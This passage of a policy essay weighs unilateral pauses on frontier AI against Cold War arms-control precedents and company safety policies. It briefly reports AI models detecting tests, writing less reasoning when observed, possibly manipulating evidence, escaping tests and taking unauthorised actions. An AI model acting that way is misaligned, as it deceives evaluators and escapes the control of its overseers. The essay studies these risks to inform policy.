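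By December 1986, they had changed their minds. In a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), seven senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, recommended resuming tests. They counted 23 American tests during the halt and feared that continuing it might harm Soviet security. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published the memo in translation.

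They also tried to preserve what the halt had gained. The Soviet Union would wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming tests, offer to stop again whenever the United States did, and carry out about as many tests as before the moratorium. In its blunter public announcement, the Soviet Union said it "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

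The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a halt of about 18 months. By mid-September it had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. In hindsight, the halt seems to have done little military harm. Moscow had accused the United States of using its tests to develop X-ray lasers for missile defence, but the United States never deployed such a weapon.

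The halt did have some delayed effects, which three physicists who took part describe in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). In July 1986, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up monitoring stations around the main Soviet test site. A month later, the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Supporters did not win over the Senate until 1992, when a law passed in October halted American testing and required talks on a full ban. Those talks produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

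Von Hippel and colleagues have good evidence that the Soviet display of openness influenced the House. Crediting the moratorium with the 1992 law is harder, because by then the Cold War was over, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Gorbachev had announced another halt to testing in October 1991. The response also took seven years, so it offers little encouragement to a government that hopes its pause will change a rival's mind within months.

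Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's advice. He announced a limited and reversible step, invited a response and offered inspections to reduce mistrust. The Reagan administration did mistrust him, but even if it had fully believed him, it would have wanted to keep testing for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. GRIT can help two countries in a trust game, where each would stop if it were sure the other would too. It is much less likely to work when the rival prefers to continue whatever the first country does.

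### Bush, Gorbachev and tactical weapons

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and its tactical nuclear weapons from ships. He also took the strategic bombers off alert. Koch (2012), who was on the staff of Bush's National Security Council, writes that by the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

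In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), Koch describes the initiatives as "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would act on its own and challenge the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement on long-range weapons depended on Soviet cooperation. Bush told Gorbachev about the plan just hours before announcing it. Gorbachev announced cuts of his own on October 5, 1991, and Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat expanded them the following January.

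The results were far larger than in the other three cases. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, in the deepest reductions ever made in nuclear arsenals.

Both governments had strong reasons for this. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991, so the United States no longer needed short-range weapons in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion. In August, Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. Soviet leaders shared this worry because many of the warheads were in republics that wanted to leave. Bush was giving up weapons of declining value in the hope that Gorbachev would secure Soviet warheads that had become a danger to everyone.

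To move quickly, the two sides made commitments that were not legally binding, and neither could verify what the other did with its warheads. American officials later accused Russia of not completing the cuts it had promised, and Russia still has several times as many tactical warheads as the United States. But the United States kept its long-range missiles and submarines, so it remained well protected even if Russia did not fully comply.

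Bush's initiative was much larger than the cautious first steps Osgood had in mind, but it fits his theory in other ways, because Bush acted before negotiating, invited a response and kept a deterrent. Large unilateral steps may be reasonable when a country no longer has much use for what it gives up.

### What carries over to AI

In 1963, 1969 and 1991, American presidents gave up things they thought the country could do without, whereas a pause on frontier AI would mean giving up something that governments now regard as central. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes the White House describing "global AI dominance" as a national strategy. An American government that paused would keep its nuclear weapons but give up far more than Kennedy or Nixon did.

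Because of this difference, a pause that required a large sacrifice would give Beijing much better evidence of American sincerity than Kennedy's pledge gave Moscow, but it would also give China much more to gain by carrying on.

How much a government thinks it would lose by pausing depends on how it sees its own technology. If American leaders became convinced that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, they would value the next generation of models about as little as Nixon valued biological weapons, and would see little loss in pausing. But China's leaders might not agree, just as the Soviet leadership wanted biological weapons long after Nixon had decided that the United States could do without them.

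Gorbachev's moratorium is the closest of the four cases to an AI pause, because he stopped developing weapons while his rival went on learning. But the comparison makes an AI pause look safer than it is. Both superpowers had mature arsenals in 1985, and 18 months of American tests did little to change the balance. If the United States were seven months ahead in AI and China kept its current pace, an 18-month American pause would leave China 11 months ahead.

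AI development would also be harder to observe than most nuclear tests. Other countries can detect the radioactive material from an explosion in the atmosphere and the tremors from a sizeable one underground. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. In this respect AI is more like biological research, where peaceful and military work can take place in similar buildings. The United States survived 20 years of uncertainty about Soviet biological weapons, but a country that paused AI development might already have lost its lead if it took even one year to discover that its rival was still racing.

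A pause may also influence the rival by a different route. Gorbachev's halt had its clearest effect on the House of Representatives, which could vote against the president's policy. China has no legislature that would do this, so an American pause would have to persuade the leadership directly, perhaps with the help of Chinese scientists. That could be quicker if Xi Jinping were receptive, as Khrushchev was in 1963, but if he were not, there would be few other ways to change China's policy.

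Ferguson sees another, more encouraging difference. The Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits on its forces until it had caught up with the United States, but China has reason to want an agreement now, because it is behind and must fear what a stronger America might do. Ferguson is arguing for arms control between the two countries, not for one of them to stop alone. The 1963 treaty offers some support for his view of China, since Khrushchev signed it while the Soviet Union was behind. But Khrushchev had refused to let foreign inspectors in, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the country was. China might likewise accept a limit but refuse the inspections that would show whether it was complying.

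Osgood's theory supports a short, reversible pause more than an open-ended one. The nearest equivalent to Kennedy's pledge would be a promise not to begin large training runs for three months unless China did, made just after American companies had finished a round of them. This would be fairly safe, but China might reasonably see it as a rest between rounds. A longer halt would be more convincing, but it would soon stop being the small step that Osgood recommended.

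### Why the four cases give no success rate

These four cases can't be used to predict how often restraint will work. In three of them, the rival signed a treaty or announced matching cuts. That is a success rate of 75 percent, or 50 percent if the biological weapons treaty counts as a failure because the Soviet Union broke it. But the cases were chosen because they ended differently, and that choice largely determined the proportion of successes. The best-known cases are also unlikely to be typical, since historians have little reason to write about a small gesture that a rival ignored.

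The count also depends on when you judge each case. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing in March 1958. That August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through some last tests and had stopped by November. The Soviet initiative looked like a success at that point, but it looked like a failure in September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin and the United States followed within weeks. Two years later, the negotiations that had begun during the moratorium led to the partial test ban.

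These cases are not independent, because the same two countries took part each time and remembered what had happened before. The Reagan administration cited the 1961 collapse of the test moratorium as a reason to reject Gorbachev's offer in 1985. A country that pauses AI development and then restarts abruptly may therefore make its rival less willing to join the next pause.

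## Setting the start, the end and the credibility of a pause

A pause that seems worthwhile in theory can still fail if it is badly timed or if the rival does not find it credible.

### When to start

A lead-spending pause should start just before AI becomes dangerous, so that safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a West that is two years ahead and pauses for 1.9999 years. That would leave a margin of less than an hour, so the example is not a practical timetable. He admits that perhaps nobody knows how close the danger is or how long the lead is, and people who favour this kind of pause therefore advise very conservative estimates of both.

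But a government worried about both the danger and its lead will tend to start a pause early and end it early. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and dangerous AI is a year of American progress away, though nobody knows this. A cautious government stops now and restarts after five months. It is then still a year of development away from the dangerous stage, and will have only two months of lead left for another pause when it gets there.

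Waiting until the last moment to pause has its own risks. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger (2026) compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff. Anyone who plans to brake at the last moment has to know where the cliff is, brake before reaching it, and make sure nobody cuts the brakes in the meantime. If each of these independently had a 70 percent chance of success, the plan would work about a third of the time. Krueger also expects stopping to become harder every day, as AI companies grow richer and more of society depends on their products.

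A late pause may also let competitors gain more ground per month. Rodriguez points out that once AI systems do all the work of AI research, a competitor could make several months' progress during a one-month pause.

Krueger, however, argues for an international stop. Krueger thinks the United States could halt alone sooner than it could reach an agreement, but that a unilateral pause "expires" after a few months or, with luck, a few years. Researchers might not have learned enough by then.

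How long a government can wait before pausing depends partly on how fast it can act. In the discussion of *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, one commenter thinks Washington could achieve most of the effect by telling the big American developers to stop and working out the details later. The commenter cites the controls the government had just placed on Anthropic's Fable model. Those controls affected a finished model, and it is easier to see whether a company has withdrawn a product than whether it has stopped training the next one. Another commenter gives about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, because an early pause could discredit the idea if it let China catch up without removing much immediate danger.

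In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the safety policies that AI companies now use, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the whole world would pause at once. He was less sure about a pause that covered only some countries, because researchers might move abroad, and progress after the pause could be extraordinarily fast if chips and methods kept improving. He still thought, with very low confidence, that an American law against training models larger than the existing ones would probably be good, even without progress on international enforcement, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He guessed that an executive order would be a bad idea if the next president was likely to overturn it.

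Alexander now prefers a global pause. In *Open Thread 427* (spring 2026), he complained that the debate was stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, has become more doubtful about one company pausing first. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He expects Anthropic to stay in that zone for a long time. If it paused while in that zone, he thinks, most people would see it as crying wolf, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the company, but the grey zone is a real problem for anyone who hopes to persuade others by pausing.

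When to start a pause therefore depends on its purpose. A government that wants to persuade Beijing should start when the evidence would worry a Chinese official, perhaps straight after a serious accident, but one that mainly wants time for research can start in the grey zone, because its own researchers do not need convincing.

### When to stop

A pause can last too long or end too soon. Matthew Barnett, who worries about the first, points to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground. Nora Belrose worries about both. She expects the decision to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, but she also expects political pressure to end the pause quickly as other countries catch up. A country acting alone is more likely to end its pause too soon than too late, because it will be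 under pressure to resume before a rival catches up. But a government whose voters dislike AI might keep the pause anyway.

Someone also has to judge whether the conditions for ending the pause hold, and that judge may be under pressure to reach a particular answer. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to slow down or stop if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky, who worked there, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them. He does not think the company decided unreasonably, but he wanted the pressure gone. During a national pause, developers would press for a finding that the next model is safe, and officials who had staked their careers on the pause might press for the opposite. An independent panel should therefore judge the safety evidence, and the intelligence agencies should estimate the lead. Elected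 leaders can then decide how to respond.

The panel could not rely on good behaviour in tests. OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. For the most capable systems, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

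The table gives illustrative rules for the United States, whose lead is probably about seven months but could be four to nine.

| Stage | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A model can double the pace of AI progress, or breaks out of a test and attacks outside systems, and the lowest credible estimate of the lead is at least four months | Frontier training and capability experiments stop, and Washington invites Beijing to stop and offers inspections |
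| Success through research | The panel accepts evidence that developers can control the next generation of models, and two outside teams reproduce it | Training resumes in steps, with a new check before each |
| Success through agreement | China stops comparable work and lets inspectors confirm it | The pause continues on terms that both countries accept |
| Failure on the lead | The lowest credible estimate of the remaining lead falls to two months | Developers resume in steps, using whatever the research has taught them |
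| Failure on time | Six months pass without either kind of success | The pause ends unless Congress votes to extend it |

The first starting condition is based on Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The two-month reserve allows one month for restarting and one for outdated intelligence.

If the government could not rule out a lead of only four months, the pause would end after two months. If it established that it had started seven months ahead, the pause could last five months. If China then moved at one and a half times the expected speed, the pause would end after a little over three months. The six-month limit would end the pause only if the lead had been longer than eight months.

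Under the rules, the pause ends unless Congress acts, so it cannot continue by default. The president can end it early only after one of the findings in the table, so complaints from companies or a fall in share prices would not be enough.

A rival could still exploit the rules for ending a pause. China could hide its progress to keep the United States paused for too long, halt one visible training run while continuing elsewhere, or wait for the deadline. If China would stop only after drawing level, a rule that ends the pause when the US lead shrinks too far would end it too soon.

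### Why a promise to stay stopped is hard to keep

Before pausing, a government has reason to promise that it will stay paused whatever its rival does, because a rival that believes the promise can stop without fear of being overtaken. If the rival carries on anyway, the government may do better by breaking its promise. The rival can foresee this, so it may never believe the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

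In the earlier example, where L is 0.3 and the rival carries on, staying paused with a residual risk of 20 percent is worth about 0.63. Resuming is worth about 0.68, so the government would gain by breaking its promise to stay paused. If the residual risk were below about 14 percent, staying paused would be better than resuming, and the government would need nothing to hold it to its promise.

In the same example, if the rival does not respond, an open-ended pause is worth starting only if the residual risk is below about 11 percent. A government facing a residual risk that low would also want to stay paused. A government is tempted to break the promise when it pauses mainly in the hope that its rival will follow.

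An election could end a pause even if the risk stayed the same. Suppose the residual risk is 10 percent. A president who sets L at 0.3 would stay paused, but a successor who fears China more and sets L at 0.6 would resume. A rival therefore has to consider what the next government might think, as well as whether the current one is sincere.

A promise to resume if the rival does not follow is easier to believe, because it commits the government only to what it would want to do anyway. It also limits the loss, but it weakens the moral signal. If a government calls frontier AI a threat to every human life but says it will resume building it in six months unless China stops, it seems to find the threat tolerable. American officials could reply that a Chinese system would be at least as dangerous as their own, but Chinese officials might still conclude that Washington cares more about winning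 than about the danger.

The right to resume also helps in bargaining. Karnofsky compares the leader in a race to a player offering a draw, which is more credible from someone who is winning. He thinks competitors are more likely to accept a general slowdown if they do not expect to win without one. A country gradually loses this advantage during an open-ended pause, but keeps some of it if it can restart while still ahead.

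### What the companies promised and did

AI companies have tested both kinds of promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment was never absolute, and under a later version Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

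In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave two reasons besides the change in the political climate. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high. Second, some of the later safeguards were beyond what any company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

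Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety and it cannot match them. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition holds, so a competitor would have trouble relying on these promises. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

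Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks people had relied on the old commitments and that dropping them made later coordination harder, both among companies and with governments. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise. Ruben Bloom recalls an assurance in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did.

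Karnofsky replies that a company cannot foresee what it should do well enough to bind itself, and that admitting one company cannot keep the risk low might encourage regulation. The researcher known as davidad goes further and thinks racing is now better than slowing down voluntarily, which he considers a nice idea in 2024, when it might have led to a multilateral agreement.

The critics have the stronger argument about credibility, even if Karnofsky is right about the policy. A company that drops a promise when keeping it starts to hurt its business gives others a reason to trust its next promise less. The episode also supports stating from the start when a promise will stop applying. If Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause only while it had a significant lead, it would have had less to retract.

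OpenAI's clause on competitors lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The clause avoids that embarrassment, but if every developer had one, a single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. Still, because it depends on a release that everyone can see, it is much harder to abuse than a clause that depends on what a company suspects its rivals of doing in private.

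Then, in the summer, both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while researchers used smaller runs to test safeguards and gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent. OpenAI did not state what result would allow the large run to begin, so outsiders could not judge whether it restarted for good reasons.

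Anthropic stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, and most of that training had resumed by September 1 (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The public learned of Anthropic's pause only when the company announced it, and a pause cannot persuade competitors to join if they do not know about it.

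These pauses count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But they were short and partial, and both followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies. OpenAI also cited a threshold in its safety framework that Astra might have crossed, so written rules may have played some part. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler says the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

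### What a law can add

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its commitment was that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if only the careful ones stopped. A law removes that problem within one country. A government can also demand to see training records, send inspectors into data centres, and have its security agencies help protect the most dangerous models from theft.

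The United States can also make its own promise harder to break. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute requires a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Congress could require a public finding before any early restart and let courts block a restart without one. Foreign inspectors would make a secret restart riskier. Each measure would help persuade Beijing that a pause was real, though Beijing would know that a later Congress could repeal the law.

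No court can make a country stay paused once its legislature has changed its mind. Leaders' past statements also affect whether a promise to pause is credible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". If the same administration later promised to stay paused whatever China did, few people in Beijing would believe it. They might believe a promise of a six-month trial with a stated exit, because it would fit better with what American officials have said they want.

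### Signs that a pause is failing

A government should decide before the pause which signs of failure it will look for, since officials who have defended a policy in public may be slow to notice that it isn't working. Several of these come from Belrose's list of the ways a pause could go wrong:

- Companies or illegal laboratories in the pausing country rent computing power abroad. Payments to foreign data centres and unexplained improvements in models could reveal this.
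- Researchers take jobs with developers in countries that have not paused, or companies open new laboratories there. A few departures matter little, but the loss of whole teams could speed up the rival.
- Developers train models that stay just inside the legal definition and are nearly as capable as the ones it forbids.
- Safety researchers spend much of the pause waiting for permission to run experiments, so the country uses up its lead and learns little.
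- The rival increases its spending on chips and research to take advantage of the pause, or its models catch up faster than the government had planned for.
- Politicians argue about whether to lift the pause without referring to the safety findings.

These signs need different responses. If developers at home are evading the rules, the government can tighten the definition or its inspections and continue the pause. If safety researchers are waiting for permits, it can approve their work faster. But if a rival is catching up too quickly, better enforcement at home cannot slow it, and the government has to end the pause while it still has some of its lead.
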